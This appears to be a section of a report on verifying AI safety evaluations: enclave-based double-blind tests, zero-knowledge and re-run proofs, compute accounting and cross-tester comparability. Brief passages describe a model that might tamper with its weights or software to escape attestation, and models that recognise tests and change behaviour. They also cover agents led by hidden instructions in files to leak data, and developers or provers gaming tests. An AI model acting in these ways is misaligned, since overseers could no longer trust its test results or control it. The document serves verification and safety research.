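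The measurements must also cover everything that can affect the program. Before WhatsApp launched a feature that processes private messages in enclaves, security auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised its privacy. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has since fixed them. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), any input that the enclave fails to measure can become a vulnerability.

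Reproducible builds do not solve the equivalent problem for a model's weights. Developers cannot currently repeat a training run and get an identical file, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. A matching hash therefore shows that a model is unchanged, but not how the developer trained it.

### Two secrets in one machine

An enclave could help when a company will not show a tester its weights and the tester will not show the company its questions. Testers have good reason to worry about leaks, since research cited by Trask and colleagues found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models examined. Contracts and promises not to record the questions give some protection but may not prevent an accidental leak. The company could instead hand over its weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received a leading model's weights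 just to keep its questions secret.

A standard puzzle in cryptography shows how an enclave might help. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave containing a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Both millionaires read the program, check the attestation report and send in their balances.

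An AI test is harder because the programs may be secret too. The company's code for running the model can reveal how the model is built, and the tester's code can reveal how the tester scores the answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. These operations are too basic to be trade secrets, and none of them can send data out of the enclave.

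The list restricts where hidden code can send data, but not what the code calculates. A company could combine permitted operations into a filter that made its model refuse dangerous requests during the test. The score would then be misleading, even though the questions remained secret.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tried the method with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that manages the exchange. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It tested GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that anyone can download, on five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked a real secret. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI.

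A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code before the enclave ran it on the real versions. Even with everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent almost all the rest preparing and approving the computation.

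Google DeepMind then used the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights it keeps secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the work on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask and colleagues give the technical details in *Double Blind Evals*. They call the model "frontier class", although Flash Lite was the cheapest version of Gemini 2.5.

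One of the testers was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. Brundage and others have proposed a scale of assurance for AI audits whose highest level is "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough to support agreements between countries, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

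AVERI took its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark developed by the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice questions and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* AVERI's came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They were designed to get the model to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and violent crime, or to produce hate speech or encourage self-harm. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

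AVERI's test ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. Google sent its weights to the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted its questions, then decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

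Under the procedure, the enclave runs only code that both sides have reviewed and approved, and they decide beforehand who will receive the results. The side that launches and pays for the enclave has only one extra power, which is to switch it off. The paper does not say who launched it in the pilot, but the machines belonged to Google, which could have cut the power anyway. A host that cannot see the answers would find it hard to stop a test just because the model was doing badly, but it could still prevent the test from finishing.

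### What a distrustful outsider could conclude

Trask and colleagues report how the tests worked but give no scores, so a foreign regulator can learn something about the method from the paper, but not whether Gemini is safe.

The paper acknowledges several compromises. Gemini's code used proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering work to replace. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to a list of permitted operations. The enclave's operating system is open source, and outsiders have validated the process that compiles it. But that process uses private signing keys, so nobody without them can produce an identical file. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report.

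| Part of the system | Who vouched for it | What the tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU | Intel and Nvidia | The manufacturers' certificates, to the extent that it did not rely on Google to check them |
| Operating system | Google, which published the expected hashes | The source code, but not by rebuilding the file |
| PySyft | OpenMined | The source code |
| Code that runs Gemini | Google | Only some of it |
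| Attestation report | Google's services | Google's signature |

The last row matters most to a distrustful relying party. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider cannot cheat without the manufacturer's help. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the report, so it might have been able to cheat without help from Intel or Nvidia.

AVERI's decision was still reasonable if its main concern was that Google might accidentally train on the questions. The enclave makes such an accident much less likely, and Google would have risked its reputation by sabotaging its own demonstration. But a relying party that considered Google capable of deliberate deception could not conclude that the questions had stayed secret. The paper is not independent confirmation, because its 30 authors come from the organisations that took part, and half of them list an affiliation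 with Google.

Even a flawless enclave would not show whether the model tested is the one on sale. Trask and colleagues describe no comparison between the weights in the enclave and those that Google's customers use. The enclave could include a hash of the weights in its signed result. If Google also served its customers from enclaves, those could report a hash of their weights, and anyone could compare the two hashes.

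A company could also run many genuine tests and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention an AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the score of the best one. Attestation would not have exposed this, because all 27 results could have been authentic. The relying party would need a list of all the tests, each registered before anyone knew its result.

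Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help test highly advanced models. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. Ordinary attestation does not guarantee this, because it records software as it loads. Trask and colleagues warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had sent out its signed hash. A capable model might find a similar opening. Preventing this would require software that kept measuring the system while the model ran, and that the model could not alter.

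The main bottleneck in the pilots was the human work needed for legal agreements and code review. The encryption slows computation by less than 5 per cent, according to an Nvidia estimate that Trask and colleagues cite. They hope that standard procedures will eventually make a secure test as easy to recognise as the padlock icon in a web browser.

Privacy technology can sometimes speed up the legal work. In a pilot of international data sharing, the British health data service NDRS obtained approval in about two months, a process that usually takes more than a year, according to Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025). The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI when the data or models must stay confidential, according to NIST.

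These projects used enclaves and similar tools alongside contracts. Rival governments could not rely on contracts in the same way, so they would have to depend more on the technology than any of the pilots did.

### A chip maker under a rival's law

Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the main suppliers of the processors in these pilots, are all American companies. Suppose the United States claims that a model passed an agreed safety test in an enclave, and China has to decide whether to accept the result. The US government might compel a manufacturer to certify a signing key that was not inside a genuine chip. An ordinary computer with that key could sign a report containing whatever measurements China expected. Chinese experts could check every signature and rebuild every program without finding anything wrong.

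A Chinese company that put its own model into the enclave would risk having it stolen. The manufacturer might be able to extract the weights if it had kept a copy of the chip's secret numbers or built in a hidden way to read its memory. Using a Chinese chip would reverse these problems, since the United States would then have to trust a company under Chinese law.

The argument that the provider and the manufacturer are unlikely to collude is also weaker here. A customer may see Google and Intel as companies with separate interests, but a rival government sees two companies subject to orders from Washington. *Double Blind Evals* reports a test in which a Singaporean government body accepted such an arrangement, but Singapore has friendly relations with the United States and risked only a set of test questions.

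A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to settle suspicions about a foreign chip. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia sold in China. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 there, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

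The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was mature. The statement did not mention any examination of an H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone remotely access or control them. A summons is a demand for an explanation and not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

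Nvidia was in effect being asked to prove that its H20 chip had no backdoor. A signed report from the chip would not have helped, because Nvidia was the company under suspicion and had both made the chip and certified its signing key. Nvidia could have let inspectors compare its designs with finished chips, but that would have revealed valuable secrets, and inspectors can miss a hardware Trojan even when they have the designs.

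The regulator may not have believed the allegation when it issued the summons, since a government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips has other reasons to raise doubts about foreign ones. Either motive would make it difficult for China to accept Nvidia's signature as the basis of an agreement. The two governments may also disagree about what counts as a back door. A feature that reports a chip's location could help the United States detect smuggling, but China could regard it as surveillance.

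Rivals could avoid relying on one manufacturer by running the same test on an American chip and a Chinese one. If they accepted the score only when both chips produced it, neither government could forge a result alone. But the company would have to put its entire model into both enclaves, and a flaw in either could expose it. A signing device can divide a key among several chips because no single chip needs the whole key, but dividing an ordinary AI computation this way is much harder because a chip normally has to read the weights to use them.

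The rivals could instead develop an enclave that both had vetted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features built into AI chips. The remaining work it lists includes open-source designs for those features, a way to check a scanned chip against its design, and the adoption of the new designs in leading AI chips.

That could take years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop related chip mechanisms, then another four years to deploy them widely. Ansari warns that developing the mechanisms most useful for treaties could take about as long as a few companies continue to dominate advanced chipmaking. After that, it will be harder to get the mechanisms into most of the world's AI chips.

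The enclave's location matters too, because researchers with physical access to machines have broken enclave protections. The blogger deeglaze argues in *Move fast, make shit* that customers therefore have to trust their cloud host, and that a host has no business reason to attack its customers unless someone forces it to. That is reassuring for a company renting a server, but much less so for a government whose rival owns the building, because the rival might have strong reasons to attack the enclave and could give a well-equipped laboratory months to do so.

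Ansari thinks verification hardware does not need to be tamper-proof. He proposes a standard closer to that of nuclear inspectors, under which tampering would leave evidence. This could work for test results, because a relying party that found a broken seal could reject the result and demand another test. It offers less protection for secrets, because a company that finds a broken seal on the enclave cannot get its stolen weights back.

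### Models that need many chips

Each pilot used a single enclave, and the H100 in the Gemini test had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it needs at least 13 such chips, before counting working memory. Every chip and the connections between them then need protection. OpenMined and its partners warned after the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster might reveal proprietary information about a model, even if the messages were encrypted.

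Enclaves are widely available on ordinary processors but not consistently on the accelerators that do most AI work, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Google Cloud announced an expansion of its enclave hardware in June 2026 (Lugani and Narjala, *Verifiable, private AI*, 2026). Trask and colleagues have not yet done double-blind testing across many machines, which they describe as the next milestone. An agreement on training runs would require still more, because a large run can use tens of thousands of chips.

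Jin and colleagues propose to keep most of the work outside the enclave. A cloud provider adapting a model to a customer's data records the state of the calculation at regular points and sends the customer hashes of those records. The customer later picks some sections of the calculation at random, and an enclave recalculates them and compares the results with the records. Each section covers only a few layers of the model and a few training steps, so it fits in the enclave's memory. The enclave is on the provider's premises, so the weights never leave the provider. The customer must still trust the enclave that does the checking.

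## Proving or re-running a declared computation

A government that will not accept a chip maker's signature needs evidence it can check on its own computers. The prover can supply a mathematical proof that it carried out a computation correctly, or let the government repeat a random part of the work.

Mathematical proofs are appealing because their validity does not depend on who produced them. Engineers in Beijing and Washington who run the same checking program on the same proof will get the same answer, and each government can write that program itself.

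### Proofs that hide the weights

Checking a calculation can take far fewer steps than doing it. Most of the computation in running an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a prover claims that Y is the product of W and X, and each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 10^12 steps. The verifier can instead draw a random list of numbers, r, and compare W(Xr) with Yr, which takes about 3 × 10^8 steps. If Y is wrong and r comes from a large enough range, the two results will almost certainly differ. The prover cannot choose a wrong Y to pass this check because it has to state Y before it learns r.

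This check requires the verifier to have W, which in an AI model contains the secret weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* also relies on random challenges but keeps the weights hidden. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. Unlike an ordinary hash, it lets the prover prove facts about calculations that use those weights. A valid proof shows that the stated result is correct and reveals nothing else about the weights. A prover making a false claim has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

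Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply this idea to a language model's test score:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the model's architecture, the scoring method and the range of scores that will pass.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and returns the score with a proof.
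5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts the model if the proof is valid and the score is in the agreed range.

The developer commits to the weights before it receives the test texts, so it cannot train the model on them. But it does see the texts, so the method protects only one of the two secrets in a double-blind test, and the auditor needs new texts each time. Someone must also check that the committed weights belong to the model the public uses.

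### The cost of a proof

Running a model with 7 billion weights on a short text normally takes well under a second. Proving one such run with zkLLM took 388 seconds, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The same paper tests a much faster method, in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals a small random sample of them, but the sample includes some of the weights.

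Liang and colleagues report shorter proving times for larger models, but they added up separate timings of the main operations on synthetic data and did not time a complete proof. Committing to the weights takes roughly another two minutes per billion weights, but the developer does this only once per model. At that rate, committing to a trillion weights would take about a day and a half on the single Nvidia A100 chip they used.

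Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, scaled proofs to a model with 70 billion weights by proving only a sample of the calculation. They divided one run of the model into 163 parts and committed to the values passing between the parts. They then proved the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. Their prototype is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs may leak information about the weights.

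| System | Weights in the model | What the timing covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One complete run | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Main operations of one run | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Seal, Then Sample | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 1,259 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Kaizen | 10 million | One training step | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |

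Proving time also rises with the length of the text. In tests on small GPT-2 models, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that lengthening the text from 4 to 32 word fragments increased proving time by about 1.8 times. Real requests can contain many thousands of fragments.

The last row of the table shows why proofs of training lag so far behind. Kaizen, an earlier system whose timings Liang and colleagues cite, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step on a very small network. Proving 100,000 steps at that pace would take almost three years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) addresses the narrower task of proving that a developer adapted an existing model with approved data and agreed settings. It keeps the training examples secret but works only with training methods that adjust a small share of the weights.

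Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by certifying only the finished model's score and proving nothing about its training. That could be enough for a customer or a foreign regulator, but a government could not use the certificate to learn how large its rival's training run was.

### What a proof still takes on trust

The equations in the proof must describe the real model. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so the prover has to convert the model first. Lim and Yong converted a model with 1.1 billion weights and found that it chose the same next word fragment as the original about 85 per cent of the time. If the developer serves the original to the public, a proof about the converted version is weaker evidence of how the original behaves.

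Some proof systems also depend on numbers that someone generates during setup, and anyone who keeps the secret behind those numbers can forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated their own numbers for testing and say that real use would require an authenticated procedure. Two rival governments could each contribute random numbers to that procedure, and neither could forge a proof as long as one of them deleted its contribution. Liang and colleagues use a type of commitment that does not need this setup.

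### Re-running part of the work

Re-running takes less computation than proving because the prover does its ordinary work on ordinary chips and the verifier repeats only a small part of it. In *proof-of-learning*, a version for training, the prover sends the verifier hashes of its data, code and regularly saved states, as in Jin and colleagues' enclave method. The verifier later picks some intervals of the training at random and repeats them.

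Both sides secure a separate group of computers, which takes the place of an enclave and repeats the chosen training steps. These computers check the prover's files against the hashes and report to the verifier only whether the result matches the next saved state.

Both sides must trust the computers that re-run the work, as with any information barrier, but there is far less equipment to vet and guard than in a full data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things still to be built. It also calls for tests that can detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run dishonestly.

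In Jin and colleagues' tests of their enclave method, keeping the necessary records slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent for models with 8 and 14 billion weights and took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Repeating one section took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. By comparison, they put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at thousands of times the computation needed to run a model normally.

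### Why honest results differ

A re-run can give a slightly different answer even when the prover is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of the steps affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

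AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. A different order can change the rounding, and therefore the result. The differences are usually tiny, but occasionally one changes which word a chatbot picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

The verifier therefore has to accept results within some tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, the verifier will accuse honest provers, and if it is too loose, a dishonest prover can hide changes. Jin and colleagues tested how much a prover could hide when a model is answering requests. With a common 16-bit number format, some deliberate changes that altered the model's output were no larger than ordinary rounding errors. Switching to a 32-bit format reduced the rounding errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so they no longer hid these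 changes.

That solution slows computation, because an A100's peak speed falls from 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats to 19.5 trillion in full 32-bit. Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker would have little time to work out a suitable change while a customer was waiting for an answer, but they do not treat this as a guarantee. Their results for training were more encouraging, because an attacker had to change the weights by far more than the rounding error to plant a backdoor or a targeted error, even in the 16-bit format.

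*DiFR* (2025) offers two ways to check a model's answers despite these differences. Chatbots use random numbers to choose among plausible words. In the first method, the prover and verifier generate those numbers from the same starting value, or seed, so the verifier can check whether the prover's choices fit the declared model. This method reliably detects a wrongly configured model from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 word fragments. The second method compares values from inside the model and does not need a shared seed. With as little as one fragment, it can detect subtle changes, such as small errors caused by lower-precision arithmetic.

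At those batch sizes, the first method can check only the batch as a whole, not individual answers, so a prover that used a different model for one request in a thousand might go unnoticed. The second method protects better against this, but the prover has to record and hand over more information.

The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. The article gives no results from either project.

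### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction p of the prover's records are false. If the verifier picks one at random, the chance that it is true is 1 − p. If the verifier makes k independent picks, the chance that they are all true is (1 − p)^k. The probability of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The 96 per cent given earlier for the network gateway assumes that 0.1 per cent of records are false (p) and 3,200 are checked (k). The chance of missing every false record is then 0.999^3,200, or about 4 per cent. The total number of records hardly matters. As long as one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million. For 95 per cent confidence of catching at least one false record, about 3/p checks are needed.

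Sampling gives less assurance when the prover needs only one false record. If one record among a million is false, 3,200 checks have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Lim and Yong's test on the 70-billion-weight model has a similar weakness. They always prove the first and last parts but sample only 3 of the other 161, so they have a 1.9 per cent chance of finding a single false part among those 161. Reaching a 95 per cent chance would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

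Like the random selection of devices, sampling records works much better against large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 per cent of the sections would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing a provider that skipped half the training steps. If the provider altered a tenth of the weights in a single step, checking half the sections would catch it only half the time. A verifier most worried about one kind of cheating can improve these odds by concentrating on the sections where that cheating would have to occur.

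The formula also assumes that the prover commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Some systems use the records to calculate which parts to check. This saves a round of messages, but it lets the prover insert a false record, see which parts would be checked, and try again until the check misses the false part. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop for a GPT-2 model. With the small sample in their 70-billion-weight test, a cheating prover would need only 1.02 attempts on average.

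The challenge must therefore come from a source the prover cannot predict, and only after the verifier has received the commitment. The verifier could supply a random number, or the two sides could generate one together, as they would in Cankaya and colleagues' network gateway. The prover must also register only one set of records per job, since otherwise it could register many and later choose the set that passes. An agreement would also have to specify what happens when a prover does not answer a challenge, because a cheating prover has an incentive to claim a disk failure when the challenge would expose it.

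### Work that nobody declared

All these methods check the records that the prover submits. If the prover leaves out a secret training run, every record could still be true, and all 3,200 of the verifier's samples would pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats finding undeclared work as a separate goal, which includes accounting for all the computing in known data centres and looking for hidden ones.

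Each nuclear facility gives the IAEA a complete list of its material, which the agency compares with its own measurements to detect losses (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Krawec suggests a similar inventory of data centre hardware but considers it hard to achieve soon, because no international body has the power to demand one.

For AI, inspectors would also have to check whether the declared jobs account for all of the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its declared jobs account for 60 million. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the missing 12 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The prover may say that the chips were idle or under repair, and the verifier needs a way to test this.

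A power meter might help, since every operation uses energy and the meter can sit on the supply cable, outside the prover's computers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work such a meter could miss. They assume that nobody can falsify its readings and that the declared work really took place. The total energy is then

E = r_d·C_d + r_h·C_h + E_0.

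Here C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the average energy per operation of each kind, and E_0 covers everything else, such as cooling and the power an idle chip draws. The meter measures only E.

On an A100, the energy per 16-bit operation varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The verifier has to allow for numbers that need more energy, so a cheat can choose numbers that need less for its declared work and use the difference for hidden work. With 8-bit numbers, hidden operations took as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

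If the declared work uses a fraction h of the chip's capacity, two limits apply to the hidden work, both measured as a share of the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The spare energy allows at most h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26, or about 2.14h + 0.26, where the 0.26 reflects uncertainty about E_0. The remaining time allows at most 2(1 − h), because 8-bit operations run up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A cheat can hide the most work at h = 0.42, where both limits equal about 1.16.

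In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the chip could do at full speed with 16-bit numbers. A real cheat may not be able to reach this upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid 41 per cent while using no more energy than an honest run. The bound falls to 66 per cent if the verifier assumes that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which training a leading model would probably require.

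The verifier could narrow the range further by re-running the declared work and measuring its energy use. This would lower the original bound from 116 per cent to 34 per cent, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed. No currently deployable method can provide that, and without it the bound stays near 100 per cent. The lowest figure, 5.9 per cent, also depends on assuming that the cheat's hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads tested and that its chips never drop to the power level of a cold, unused chip.

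In a data centre with 100,000 chips, even 5.9 per cent of capacity would equal the full capacity of 5,900 chips. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their result carries over to a whole data centre. They tested individual A100s, a design from 2020, and read the energy from each chip's own counter. An external meter would also measure cooling and power losses, which would widen the uncertainty.

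The assumption that the declared work took place is also demanding. Research describes "hollow" models that can pass zero-knowledge proofs with little computation, so a prover might declare a large job, run a much smaller imitation and use the time saved for something else. Power meters also cannot reveal a data centre that the verifier does not know about.

### Valid proofs and unsafe models

Even if a government could prove that its rival had trained no model with more than 10^25 operations, it would not know whether the rival's models were dangerous. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model trained below the limit next year might be more capable than one trained above it today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that verification does not solve the separate problem of choosing technical rules that achieve their purpose.

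A proven test score has similar limits. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate covers one stated property on the texts the auditor chose and is not a broader guarantee of the model's safety or origin. A model might refuse every dangerous request in the auditor's test but comply when a user rephrases one, and the proof of its perfect score would still be valid.

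## Whether two testers measure the same thing

A valid proof can show that a model earned a certain score on one set of texts. But a second tester that uses its own questions and marking method may get a different score from the same model, even if both testers are honest and competent. A government or regulator that receives both results has to work out whether they conflict.

A test is *repeatable* if the same tester gets the same result again under the same conditions. It is *reproducible* if a different tester, with its own staff and equipment, gets that result too. It is *valid* if it measures what the tester claims. Two results are *comparable* if any difference between them comes from the models and not from the tests.

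A repeatable result can still be wrong. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* compares how language models and human experts rated simulated counselling sessions. When three of the models rated the same sessions three times, their scores had a reliability of 0.85 to 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement. Reliability was only 0.20 for individual experts and 0.79 for the panel's average. A single expert is therefore a poor standard for checking whether a model's consistent ratings are also right.

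*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) proposes treating AI tests like other scientific instruments, whose users state their precision (how much repeated measurements vary) and resolution (the smallest change they can detect). If a model passes 46 per cent of 156 tasks, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54/156), or about 4 percentage points. If two testers each drew their own 156 tasks from the same large pool, their scores for the model would differ by more than 11 points about one time in 20 through chance alone.

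### What can change a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the main international effort to make AI tests comparable. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates it.

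Two testers who name the same model may not have tested the same system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice document from the NAAIMES network, warns that companies hosting a model may run it with less precise arithmetic or limit how much text it can process at once. Developers also update models without notice, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out. NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with the developer's own scores and investigating large gaps. This can catch a faulty setup, but it helps little if the relying party distrusts the developer's scores.

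Results also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and records what it does. OpenAI notes that a standard harness may suit comparing systems under identical conditions but can understate what a model can do. A tester looking for a model's upper limit will adjust the harness to get its best performance. Two testers could therefore report scores of 20 and 45 per cent for the same model and both be right, because they asked different questions. NAAIMES advises evaluators to mark answers the same way every time, but to standardise prompts and settings only as far as the test's purpose requires.

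The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten. A tester who reports the average success rate per attempt will publish 10 per cent, while one who counts a task as solved after any success will publish 65 per cent. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

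Testers also get different amounts of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An evaluator with 20 days might find an ability that an equally skilled one missed in four.

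A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. The result is then a poorer guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use. Two testers' results also become harder to compare, because one tester's simulation may be more convincing than the other's. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test, but warns that a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

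### The joint testing exercises

Members of the network ran joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the results of a third in July 2025. They mainly aimed to improve testing methods rather than to rank models.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which involved every current member except the United States. The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. A third model and people who knew the language each graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

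The human and automated graders disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5 per cent. Many disagreements concerned answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The automated grader often marked these answers as acceptable because of the warning.

Translation caused a different problem with a prompt that tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt did not test for misuse there. If a model helped, testers in two countries could reach opposite results without either making an error, because their copyright laws differ.

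The same nine participants took part in the third exercise, which tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless requests that could lead the agent to leak private information, for instance because a file it had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Human graders judged that the larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23 per cent.

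Two other models also graded the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the averages at about 23 and 28 per cent. If a model grader disagreed with the humans on 23 per cent of tasks, and always in the agent's favour, an agent that the humans scored at 46 per cent would get 69 per cent from the model. If the disagreements cancelled out, both scores would be 46 per cent, and anyone comparing only the totals would miss that the graders had marked almost a quarter of the tasks differently.

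The automated graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter, so a tester could not correct for the difference with one fixed adjustment. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partial compliance, while some automated graders passed it. The human grades were not a firm standard either, because people disagreed among themselves about tasks such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

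Some evidence suggests that simpler grading helps. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that an automated grader agreed with people more often when it only had to choose between safe and unsafe. But the discrepancies in the network's exercises arose even with two-way judgements, so simpler grading is unlikely to solve the problem for agents. Some disagreements matter little in practice. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), people chose the automated graders' label for 33 of 40 messages, and only two of the seven disagreements changed the result of a run.

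In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on hacking tasks, starting from shared settings. They gave each model ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. A correction worked out on one model may therefore not suit another. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.

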